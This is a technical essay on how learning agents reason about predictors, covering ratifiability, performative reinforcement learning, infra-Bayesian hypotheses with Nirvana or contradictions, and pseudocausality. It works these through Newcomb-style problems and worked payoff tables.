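
Fixing the policy in ν gives an ordinary environment, which correctly predicts everything the agent will observe as long as the agent keeps that policy. Experience under one policy therefore can't refute the belief that the environment is ordinary, although that belief may be badly wrong about every other policy.

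### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as a set of states in which an agent acts, where both the reward and the next state may depend on the agent's whole policy as well as its action. The policy may be random. They study value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate how much reward each action leads to in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

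In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor expects one box with the same probability but can't foresee the agent's random draw.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Agent takes both | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

A policy that takes one box with probability p earns an average of p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that nearly always takes one box gets about 10 from one box and about 15 when it tries both. It therefore takes both more often, the predictor comes to expect this, and the learner ends up earning 5.

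A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes is a best action for an agent with that policy. The term comes from philosophers who hold that a rational decision must still look best given that one has made it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, its limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner eventually almost always chooses an action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the limit policy took an action worse than another, accurate estimates would rank that action lower and the learner would move away from it. Such a learner therefore can't converge to the best policy in their version of Newcomb's problem.

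The result depends on continued exploration. A learner that stops trying both boxes may keep taking one because it never finds out about the 15. The result also depends on the predictor foreseeing the learner's probabilities but not its random draws. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action with some fixed accuracy, so the payoff depends only on the action and an ordinary model is enough. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's source code may be able to work out its probabilities but not its random draws.

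They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. They expect continuity to be common, because an environment that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour will respond continuously to those probabilities.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may not find a ratifiable policy even if one exists. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already chosen where to wait by predicting the agent's policy. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise.

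If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability y, then going to Aleppo earns 10(1 − y) on average and going to Damascus earns 10y. These are equal only when y is one half, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, earning 5 on average.

Suppose a learner goes to the city with the higher estimate 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. While it favours Damascus, it earns 1 on average in Damascus and 9 in Aleppo. Its estimates eventually shift to favour Aleppo, but then it earns 1 in Aleppo and 9 in Damascus, so it switches back. It goes to Aleppo with probability 0.1 or 0.9, never 0.5. Exploring less only moves these probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

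A softmax learner can do better because the probability it gives each action rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant of Death in Damascus in which going to Aleppo earns 5 even if Death is there. An agent that goes to Aleppo with probability y earns 20y − 15y² on average, which is five times the absent-minded driver's formula. In both problems, two independent draws from the same policy determine the result. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is y = 2/3. In simulations, the learner reliably reached this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

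But they also constructed the Repellor Problem, a three-action problem on which softmax learners fail too. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

### Comparing whole policies

More recent work on "performative" reinforcement learning uses other names for these ideas. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the ordinary environment that it brings about, which is close to being ratifiable. It is performatively optimal if it does best when we evaluate each policy in the environment it brings about. In the version of Newcomb's problem in Bell and colleagues, the stable policy earns 5 and the optimal one earns 10.

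Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first method that provably gets close to an optimal policy with a polynomial amount of computation. The learner tries slightly different policies, compares their total reward and moves in the better direction. This avoids relying on data from only one policy, but the proof requires the environment to respond smoothly to changes in policy. The method also adds a reward for acting randomly, which must be large compared with the environment's response. Every policy must also visit every state often enough, which excludes the perfect blackmailer, because a policy of refusing prevents the demand.

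*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness requirement and lets the learner draw a policy at random before each episode. The learner is then stable if no single alternative policy would earn more in the environments that the drawn policies bring about. Mandal proves that a learner can always approach a weaker, "local" form of stability, but gives an example in which no mixture of policies comes close to full stability. The local form weights each state by how often the learner's own policies visit it, while the full form uses how often the alternative would visit it. A learner can therefore be locally stable without being fully stable, because it rarely visits the states where the alternative would do better.

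Opponents are easier to learn about if they respond similarly to similar policies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves that, under a condition of this kind, a learner's regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of episodes. Regret here is the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed policy, taking into account how the opponent would have responded to that policy.

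A learner that already knows how the predictor responds can calculate the value of each policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does this for a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 and $1 in the boxes. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and it took one box whenever the accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy.

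### Treating the policy as evidence

Another approach is to keep an ordinary probability model but treat the agent's own behaviour as evidence. Everitt and colleagues do this by adding a hidden state that may affect both what the agent does and what it observes. They find two ways to extend evidential decision theory from one choice to a sequence of choices. When predicting the next observation, an action-evidential agent conditions on its history and its next action. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on what it would do in every later situation, up to the end of its life. Causal decision theory has only one extension, because intervening on later actions provides no evidence about earlier observations.

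In one example, a parasite makes people ill and also makes them more likely to pet cats. The agent may pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notes at the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent would draw that conclusion only when it met a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

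So an instruction for a situation that may never arise has affected what the agent does now. But Everitt and colleagues take conditioning on a policy to mean conditioning on the event that the coming history will be compatible with it. This tells the agent less than knowing its policy would, because a history in which no kittens appear is compatible with both a policy of petting kittens and a policy of not petting them.

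The difference matters in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that before the coin toss the agent gives even odds to being the kind that pays, and Omega rewards that kind on tails. Omega asks for money only on heads, so every tails history is compatible with both policies. Conditioning on either policy therefore leaves the agent with even odds of being the paying kind if the coin lands tails, and it expects $5,000 there. Each policy rules out half of the heads histories, which lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Paying is then worth 1/3 × (−$100) + 2/3 × $5,000 = $3,300, and refusing is worth about $3,333. Unlike an updateless agent, this agent prefers to refuse even before the toss.

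It is also odd that planning a response to heads should make heads less likely. Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could make rain unlikely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. They answer that the agent may adopt only plans it would still prefer once it rained, which rules out most such plans.

### Realizability

A Bayesian learner also needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses. If its prior gives that environment nonzero probability, the learning problem is realizable and the prior has a "grain of truth". By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the agent's predictions under the policy it follows then converge to the true probabilities. But its beliefs about what would have happened under another policy may stay wrong, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out.

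Without a grain of truth, even the predictions can fail. Suppose an agent assumes it is watching independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, but the results are one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven tosses it has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, but the next eight tosses are all tails. Its estimate keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and at the start of each run it favours the wrong side.

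A world that contains a predictor of the agent is hard to include among the agent's hypotheses. If the predictor, Omega, has a perfect model of the agent, Bob, then a perfect model of Omega would contain a perfect model of Bob. If no agent can fully model something that needs more computation than the agent itself, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega.

A commenter on the essay doubts that learning always requires such a model. Suppose a learner must find out which of two numbers someone is computing from graphs: the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner that can choose the graph can pick one in which every pair of points is joined, so that the second number is 1. Another commenter accepts the example but considers such cases contrived, and thinks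 it very implausible that a learnable set of hypotheses would include an exact description of the real universe.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular version of the problem for two learners that predict each other. Each starts with a list of policies the other might have and works out its own best policy, which may not be on the other's list. Adding it to that list changes the other learner's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from the first learner's list. The lists must contain, from the start, the best policies that learners would derive from them.

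*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of policies that has this property and contains every computable policy. Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents, and so cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. But the 2016 paper also shows that an agent may have a grain of truth, act optimally by its own beliefs, and still never learn to act optimally among other agents.

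## Writing the policy into the hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents that can't include an exact description of the world among their hypotheses. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of this difficulty. An agent that faces a predictor needs hypotheses that leave some things unspecified.

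### Sets of distributions

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and an agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over sequences, so it has to make predictions about the odd bits too. Treating them as fair coin tosses is a definite claim that may be badly wrong, even if it looks neutral.

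An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. This set includes every possible distribution over the odd bits, so the hypothesis predicts nothing about them. Kosoy argues that this avoids a false assumption that a Bayesian agent makes. Such an agent can only work with distributions it can compute, so it is certain from the start that the world is no more complicated than those distributions.

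Statisticians and economists had already studied such sets under the name "imprecise probability". For a single event, the set is a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Kosoy and Appel require the sets to be closed (they include their boundaries) and convex (they include every mixture of their members). A closed, convex set of distributions is usually called a credal set.

The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility across the set, like the player who bet on the urn of red, black and yellow balls. Suppose the street vendor can't buy a forecast and knows only that the probability of a wet day is between 0.4 and 0.7. If the true probability is in that range, umbrellas bring in at least 0.4 × $100 = $40 on average, and ice cream at least 0.3 × $60 = $18, so she loads umbrellas. Infra-Bayesian writers often describe this minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary called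 Murphy, who picks the worst member of the set.

The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It then averages the worst-case values across hypotheses, weighted by its prior, so it doesn't have to spend its life guarding against disasters, even though it can almost never rule them out. Suppose the vendor gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis above and 0.1 to another, under which thieves may take everything whatever she loads. Umbrellas are then worth 0.9 × $40 = $36 and ice cream 0.9 × $18 = $16.20. The second hypothesis lowers both values but doesn't affect her choice. It would matter only if she could do something about the thieves, and even then only in proportion to its probability.

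### One environment for each policy

For an agent that acts, a hypothesis can be a set of environments. A policy produces a distribution over histories in each environment, so the hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every policy. Kosoy and Appel call such an assignment a belief function.

Environments of the standard type still can't respond to the agent's policy, so Kosoy and Appel start from a policy-dependent environment ν(e | h, a, π) and build their hypothesis as follows:

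1. For each deterministic policy π′, put π′ in the last slot of ν. The result is an ordinary environment in which Omega has predicted π′ and behaves accordingly, whatever the agent does.
2. Collect these environments in one set, with no probabilities attached to them.
3. Add a rule to each environment. If the agent ever takes an action that π′ doesn't prescribe, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary outcome better than any real one.
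4. Judge each of the agent's policies by its worst case in the set.

Newcomb's problem with the opaque box has two policies and therefore two environments. The box is full in one and empty in the other.

| Agent's policy | One box fixed inside (box full) | Both boxes fixed inside (box empty) | Worst case without Nirvana | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0, replaced by Nirvana | $0 | $1,000,000 |
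| Take both | $1,001,000, replaced by Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without Nirvana, the agent would take both boxes, because in the worst case the opaque box is empty. With Nirvana, neither of the two cases in which Omega is wrong can be the worst, because Nirvana is better than any other outcome. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

The same argument works for any policy π, provided that every wrong prediction has some chance of being contradicted by the agent's action and that Nirvana is infinitely good. In the environment where π is fixed, an agent following π never acts against the fixed policy, so its expected utility is the ex ante value of π. In every other environment it has some chance of reaching Nirvana, so its expected utility is infinite. The minimum across environments is therefore the ex ante value of π, and the agent, which maximizes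 this minimum, chooses the policy that updateless decision theory recommends. The argument fails with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, because the agent's action can never contradict some wrong predictions.

Kosoy points out on AXRP that nothing the agent sees will contradict its belief in Nirvana, strange as that belief may seem. Omega's predictions are always right, so the agent never finds out what would happen if one were wrong.

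The construction needs deterministic policies. If the agent could toss a coin between one box and two, it would have an even chance of acting against either fixed policy, so tossing the coin would seem infinitely good. Adding environments with fixed randomized policies wouldn't help, because a single action can't contradict a prediction of "half the time". Kosoy and Appel instead treat using a random number generator as an action and its output as an observation. This also covers generators that are biased or that Omega can read.

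### The trouble with an infinite reward

Nirvana has to be very good because a wrong prediction may be unlikely to come to light. Suppose the agent's policy is worth V ex ante. In some environment with a different policy fixed inside it, the agent reaches Nirvana with probability p and otherwise gets L, which is less than V. If Nirvana is worth N, this environment is worth pN + (1 − p)L. For that to be at least V, we need

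N ≥ L + (V − L)/p.

If V is $1,000,000, L is $1,000 and p is 1%, Nirvana must be worth at least $99,901,000. If p is one in a million, it must be worth about a trillion dollars. No finite reward is enough for every p above zero, so in 2020 Kosoy and Appel made the reward infinite. They also considered instead giving the agent the highest ordinary reward at every step from then on. That version made the mathematics cleaner but handled fewer problems, since the reward can be too weak when exposure is very unlikely or far in the future.

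The infinite reward caused problems throughout the theory. An agent will give up anything for the slightest chance of it, so Kosoy and Appel had to require that, for every policy, some member of the set offers no chance of Nirvana. Expected utility also jumps from finite to infinite as soon as the chance of Nirvana rises above zero, which makes it hard to take the limits that many of the proofs depend on. To combine several hypotheses into a prior, Kosoy and Appel had to remove Nirvana, average the hypotheses and then put it back. Updating also needed special care, because the agent keeps track of what it would have earned in other branches, and an infinite amount there would outweigh everything else.

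They also found that a belief function doesn't need Nirvana. For each policy, we can keep only the distributions that assign Nirvana zero probability. The worst case stays the same, because a distribution with some chance of Nirvana is never the worst. In Newcomb's problem, this leaves each policy with one certain outcome, which is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

The belief function now depends directly on the policy, and its distributions no longer come from a set of ordinary environments. To rewrite the hypothesis as such a set, we have to add Nirvana again. This works if the belief function satisfies a condition called pseudocausality, which roughly requires that if the wrong policy is attributed to the agent, an event with nonzero probability could reveal the error.

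### From reward to contradiction

Kosoy says on AXRP that she first introduced Nirvana as an ad hoc device and later saw where it came from. The theory represents what may happen next as a set of possibilities. If the theory allows this set to be empty, the empty set can represent a contradiction, meaning that nothing can happen next. An environment then returns the empty set when the agent acts against the policy fixed in that environment.

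The value of a set is its minimum, which can only fall or stay the same as the set grows. The empty set must therefore have at least as high a value as any other set. That value is infinite if utilities have no upper limit, and 1 if they run from 0 to 1. A contradiction, which the empty set represents, therefore has maximal utility without anyone adding a reward.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel reached the same answer in a different way. They started with a hypothesis about whole histories that doesn't specify what the agent will do. To evaluate an action, the agent rules out the histories in which it does something else. A Bayesian would then divide by the probability of the action, but each distribution in a set may give the action a different probability, so dividing would lose information about how the distributions compare. Kosoy and Appel leave the remaining probabilities as they are and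 assign a fixed utility to the ruled-out histories.

To see which utility to assign, suppose there are two distributions, one giving the action probability 0.2 and the other 0.8. Under both, the action leads to an average utility of 0.5.

| Utility of ruled-out histories | Value under the first | Value under the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | The first |
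| 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 | The second |

If ruled-out histories are worth 0, the worst case comes from the distribution that assigned the action a low probability, and if they are worth 1, it comes from the one that assigned it a high probability. The second result is more sensible, because an agent working out what an action would lead to should rely on descriptions in which it takes that action. Kosoy and Appel prove that assigning 1 is equivalent to sending every ruled-out history to a contradiction.

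### States that contain a policy

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) gives a more compact version. Each outcome has a loss from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case loss.

This version replaces probability distributions with contributions. A contribution gives each outcome a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. Any missing weight is the probability of a contradiction. The expected loss of a contribution θ is

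Σ θ(x) × L(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x and L(x) is the loss of x. Missing weight adds nothing to the sum, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result.

A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution, which gives no weight to anything. If the set contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. The agent judges a supracontribution by its highest expected loss. The smaller contributions don't affect this maximum, since lowering a weight can't raise the expected loss.

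The environment is a supra-POMDP, a modified partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is a standard model in which the world has a hidden state. The state and the agent's action determine a probability for each next state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. In a supra-POMDP, the state and action instead determine a supracontribution over next states.

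To represent a predictor, Gelb lets each state consist of a policy and the observations made so far. The policy is the one that Omega has predicted, and it assigns actions to observation strings, like the doctor's 64 policies. An episode is one complete run of the problem. At the start, the state may contain any policy and has no observations. What happens next depends on the agent's action:

- If the action is the one the state's policy prescribes, the policy stays the same, and ν gives the probabilities for the next observation.
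- If the action is incompatible with the state's policy, the result is the zero contribution, so all the probability mass at that point disappears.
- If the episode is over, a new one begins, and the state may again contain any policy.

Newcomb's problem has two starting states, one for each policy. Since $1,001,000 and $0 can't occur with a perfect predictor, we can give $1,000,000 a loss of 0 and $1,000 a loss of 1. Suppose the agent takes one box. If the state contains "one box", the agent gets $1,000,000 and the loss is 0. If the state contains "both boxes", the action is incompatible with the state, so all the mass disappears and the expected loss is again 0. The worst-case expected loss of taking one box is therefore 0.

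Now suppose the agent takes both boxes. If the state contains "one box", the mass disappears and the expected loss is 0. If it contains "both boxes", the agent gets $1,000 and the loss is 1. The worst-case loss is 1, so the agent should take one box.

### The termite letter

In XOR blackmail, only part of the mass disappears. The homeowner has a 1% chance of termites. The predictor sends its letter to a payer if there are no termites and to a refuser if there are. Losses are in millions of dollars, so losing $1,000,000 counts as 1 and paying $1,000 counts as 0.001. Her policy and the policy in the starting state can combine in four ways.

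| Her policy | Policy in the state | If the letter comes | If no letter comes | Mass lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.01 × 1 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Pay | Refuse | Contradiction | 0.99 × 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Refuse | Pay | Contradiction | 0.01 × 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.01 × 1 | 0.99 × 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Suppose she pays but the state contains "refuse". With probability 0.99 there are no termites, no letter comes, and she loses nothing. With probability 0.01 there are termites and the letter comes. She pays, which is incompatible with the state's policy, so this 0.01 disappears along with the loss the termites would have caused. The expected loss is 0, so the worst state for her is the one that contains "pay", with an expected loss of 0.01099.

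Suppose instead that she refuses but the state contains "pay". The letter comes with probability 0.99, and her refusal removes all of that probability mass. With probability 0.01 she has termites and receives no letter. Without a letter, she can't contradict the state's policy, and she loses 1. The expected loss is 0.01, the same as when the state contains "refuse".

The worst-case loss is therefore 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so she should refuse. The difference of 0.00099 is the same $990 that separates the two policies in a direct calculation. For a refuser, a mismatched state can be as bad as the matching state, as long as none is worse.

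It matters that a contradiction counts as the best outcome. If lost mass counted as a loss of 1 instead, refusing in the state that contains "pay" would have an expected loss of 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. Paying would still have a worst case of 0.01099, so she would pay to avoid contradicting a prediction that nobody had made.

### Whether the device is a trick

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy on AXRP, said that infinite utility had seemed like a hack to him, and that the empty set expresses impossibility more naturally. The empty set removes the invented reward, but its value still depends on judging policies by their worst case. If the agent judged them by their best case, the same reasoning would make a contradiction infinitely bad. In Newcomb's problem, that agent would compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and also take one box. Combining an infinite penalty with worst-case judgment would make both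 policies infinitely bad, because each contradicts one of the two environments.

Each rule gives contradictions whatever value keeps impossible cases from affecting the choice, so contradictions aren't good or bad in themselves. The reason to prefer the worst case is that, if the true environment belongs to the set, the agent is guaranteed to earn at least the value it calculated, whereas the best case gives no such guarantee.

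The proof-based algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe treats contradictions similarly, since it would choose any policy it could prove it wouldn't choose. Infra-Bayesianism does the same with sets of distributions instead of proofs.

For someone who knows ν, the hypothesis already contains the answer. The environments come from ν, which specifies how Omega responds to every policy, so that person could calculate the value of each policy directly. But Kosoy is interested in what an agent could come to believe by playing the same game many times. The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning, in which the agent alternates between acting and observing, can't express that Omega will predict the agent. They can include an Omega that makes unknown predictions, acts on them and later has them tested. Kosoy considers this approach the first fully formal version of updateless decision theory,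 at least for a large class of problems. Fallenstein's formula was already precise, given the utility of each policy in each world. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way for a learner to represent how those utilities depend on its policy.

### Comparison with evidential decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, the device looks like evidential decision theory, because an evidential agent that gives wrong predictions zero probability also compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. But an evidential agent that has received the termite letter pays, whereas an updateless agent does not.

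Infra-Bayesian and evidential agents also disagree about counterfactual mugging. If losses are scaled so that gaining $10,000 counts as 0 and paying $100 counts as 1, getting nothing counts as about 0.99. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 when the state contains "pay". When the state contains "refuse", the probability mass on heads disappears and the expected loss is about 0.495, so the worst case is 0.5. An agent that refuses has a worst case of about 0.99, which occurs when the state contains "refuse". The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays, while an evidential agent that has seen heads refuses.

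These disagreements arise because the infra-Bayesian agent judges whole policies in advance. An evidential agent that conditioned on its whole policy before observing anything would rank the policies as the infra-Bayesian agent does in all three problems. But to condition on a policy, it needs a probability for that policy, and this causes the difficulties of the five-and-ten problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis doesn't need that probability because it can leave the choice of policy entirely open.

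Kosoy and Appel test this on a version of the cosmic ray problem. Going left has a utility of 0.4 and going right has a utility of 0.5, but a cosmic ray may make the agent do the opposite of what it intended, in which case the utility is 0. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an evidential agent that is almost sure it will go left does go left. For the infra-Bayesian agent, ruled-out histories have a utility of 1, and the result depends on which distributions its hypothesis contains.

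| Distributions in the hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Only one: it goes left (99.9%), or a ray sends it right (0.1%) | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| That one, and another: it goes right (99.9%), or a ray sends it left (0.1%) | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |
| It certainly goes left with no ray, or certainly goes right because of a ray | 0.4 | 0 |

With only one distribution, the agent goes right for a bad reason. It was almost sure that it wouldn't, so going right contradicts 99.9% of the probability, and contradictions count as the best outcome. The same reasoning could lead it to launch a missile because it was confident that it never would.

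Adding the second distribution solves this. Going right is now an ordinary possibility, and its worst-case value comes from the distribution in which the agent intends to go right. Under the third hypothesis, going right does cause a cosmic ray, so the agent correctly goes left. A hypothesis therefore needs a distribution for each thing the agent might do, and fixing each policy in turn provides these distributions.

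## When a wrong prediction can never be exposed

Holding each policy fixed in turn doesn't help if the agent never gets a chance to act against a wrong prediction. This happens in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million, it leaves the million out, so the agent never sees it and can't show that the prediction was wrong.

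### Four policies and four states

In Gelb's model, each starting state contains one of the four policies. With a perfect predictor nobody gets $1,001,000, so we can give $1,000,000 a loss of 0, $1,000 a loss of 0.999, and $0 a loss of 1. A contradiction also counts as a loss of 0. The table names each policy by its choice when box B is full, followed by its choice when box B is empty, so "one, both" means taking only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty.

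| Agent's policy | State has "one, one" (B full) | State has "one, both" (B full) | State has "both, one" (B empty) | State has "both, both" (B empty) | Worst case | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, one | 0 | 0 | 1 | Contradiction | 1 | 0 |
| One, both | 0 | 0 | Contradiction | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Both, one | Contradiction | Contradiction | 1 | Contradiction | 1 | 1 |
| Both, both | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

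The two policies with the lowest worst-case loss are "one, both" and "both, both", which take both boxes when B is empty. The true loss is lowest for "one, both" and "one, one", which take only box B when it is full. An agent using the model might choose "one, both", but it might equally choose "both, both" and earn $1,000, since the model ranks the two as equal. The model also ranks "one, one", which would earn $1,000,000, below "both, both".

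Box B is empty in every policy's worst case, so what the agent would do with a full box doesn't affect the comparison between policies. When the box is empty, the agent does better by taking the $1,000.

The guarantee from worst-case reasoning still holds. An agent that follows "one, both" is guaranteed at least $1,000, and in fact it gets $1,000,000. The problem is that "both, both" has the same guarantee, but an agent that follows it never gets more than $1,000.

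Even an infinite reward for contradictions wouldn't fix this, because the agent has no chance of collecting it here.

### Reversing the predictor's rule

Suppose the boxes are still transparent and the predictor is still perfect, but Omega now leaves box B empty exactly when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy never sees box B empty and gets $1,001,000.

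In this version, the model's worst-case losses match the true losses. Let $1,001,000 have a loss of 0, $1,000,000 a loss of about 0.001, and $1,000 a loss of 1. Suppose the agent follows the best policy, which is to take only box B when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. If the state's policy is to take both boxes on seeing B empty, then B is empty and the agent takes only B, which contradicts the state. If the state's policy is to take only B on seeing it empty, then B is full and the agent takes both boxes, which either contradicts the state or earns $1,001,000. The worst-case loss of the best policy is therefore 0. Similarly, always taking only B has a worst-case loss of 0.001, and the two policies of taking both boxes when B is empty have a worst-case loss of 1.

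Under the reversed rule, suppose Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes if it sees that B is empty. The agent then finds B empty and can prove Omega wrong, just as it can with a mistaken blackmailer.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that a perfect predictor causes trouble only when the agent has to make a good situation worse in order for that situation to arise. Parfit's hitchhiker is also in this position if the driver is a perfect judge of honesty.

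### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates these cases is called pseudocausality, and we can define it with the sets of compatible histories H(π). A history is possible under π if it has some chance of happening when π is the agent's actual policy. A decision problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy π* such that every policy π whose possible histories all belong to H(π*) is also a best policy.

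Suppose the agent follows π* in an environment where the fixed policy is π. If every history possible under π is compatible with π*, the agent does what π prescribes in every situation it meets, so it never reaches a contradiction and earns what π earns. If π is also worse than π*, the worst case for π* is no better than the true result of π. Pseudocausality rules this out for at least one best policy.

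Under Drescher's rule there are two best policies, and neither has the required property.

- If π* is "one, one", consider the policy "both, one". It always leads to the history in which box B is empty, the agent takes only box B, and it gets nothing. That history is compatible with "one, one", but "both, one" is not a best policy.
- If π* is "one, both", consider "both, both". It always leads to the history in which box B is empty, the agent takes both boxes, and it gets $1,000. That history is compatible with "one, both", but "both, both" is not a best policy.

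The problem is therefore not pseudocausal.

The termite letter passes the test. The best policy is to refuse, and the only alternative is to pay. Under a policy of paying, there is a 99% chance that the letter comes and the homeowner pays, and this history isn't compatible with refusing. The other possible history, in which she has termites and no letter comes, is compatible with refusing, but the problem would fail the test only if both histories were. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box passes because taking both boxes is incompatible with a policy of taking one. Counterfactual mugging passes because refusing after heads is incompatible with a policy of paying.

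The definition requires only that a wrong prediction has some chance of being exposed, however small. In a single play, a very small chance may not be enough for the model to choose correctly, though repeated play can make up for this.

Kosoy and Appel originally defined pseudocausality as a stricter condition on hypotheses, without reference to payoffs. If one of the distributions that a belief function assigns to π gives zero probability to every history incompatible with another policy, π′, then that distribution must also be in the set for π′. This is because an agent that affects the world only through its actions should get the same results from two policies that differ only in situations with zero probability.

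Under the natural belief function for the transparent boxes, "one, both" is certain to yield $1,000,000 and "both, both" is certain to yield $1,000. The history in which the agent finds B empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000 is compatible with "one, both". The stricter condition therefore requires adding that history to the set for "one, both", which lowers the policy's worst case from $1,000,000 to $1,000.

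The version with the reversed rule also violates the stricter condition, although the model handles it correctly. Always taking only box B leads to a full box and $1,000,000. This history is compatible with "one, both", which earns $1,000 under the reversed rule. Adding the history to that policy's set introduces a possible result that is far too good, but the policy's worst case is still $1,000. A prediction that the agent can't expose is harmful only if it leaves the agent worse off than a correct prediction would. The stricter condition doesn't make this distinction because it has to work for every utility function, including those that rank less money higher.

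### How much a contradiction has to be worth

When utilities range from 0 to 1 and a contradiction has utility 1, the stricter condition becomes the requirement that, for every utility function, an agent's expected utility is at least as high when its policy is mispredicted as when it is predicted correctly.

Kosoy and Appel illustrate how this can fail with an agent that dies in Egypt and comes before the god Anubis. Anubis will send the agent either to the afterlife or to Ammit, who devours the dead, depending on what he predicts it would do in one very unlikely situation in the afterlife. If he misjudges the agent, it will probably go to Ammit, and it has only a tiny chance of reaching the situation in which it could prove him wrong. That chance is worth much less than what the agent loses by being misjudged.

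There are two ways out of this. Anubis could give less weight to what the agent would do in unlikely situations, or the agent could value a contradiction more highly compared with everything else. A single inequality covers both. For hypotheses that are sets of probability distributions, it is

P(contradiction) ≥ x × d.

Here d is the total variation distance between the distribution of outcomes after the wrong prediction and the closest distribution that could follow a correct one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. If the inequality holds for every pair of policies and no real outcome has a utility above x, then allowing wrong predictions doesn't change the value of any policy.

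Suppose a misjudgment by Anubis changes the probabilities by 0.5 and gives the agent a 0.01 chance of a contradiction. Then x can be at most 0.02, so a contradiction must be worth at least fifty times as much as the best real outcome. For the transparent boxes with a perfect predictor, the change in probabilities is 1 and the chance of a contradiction is 0. The inequality fails for every x above zero, so no rescaling of the utilities will help.

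### What a state contains

Gelb's model fails on the transparent boxes even though each of its states contains a whole policy. Kosoy and Appel proved a general result that explains why. If a hypothesis describes a hidden state that changes step by step, and the agent can influence that state only by acting, then under mild technical conditions the resulting belief function is pseudocausal in the stricter sense, whatever the states contain.

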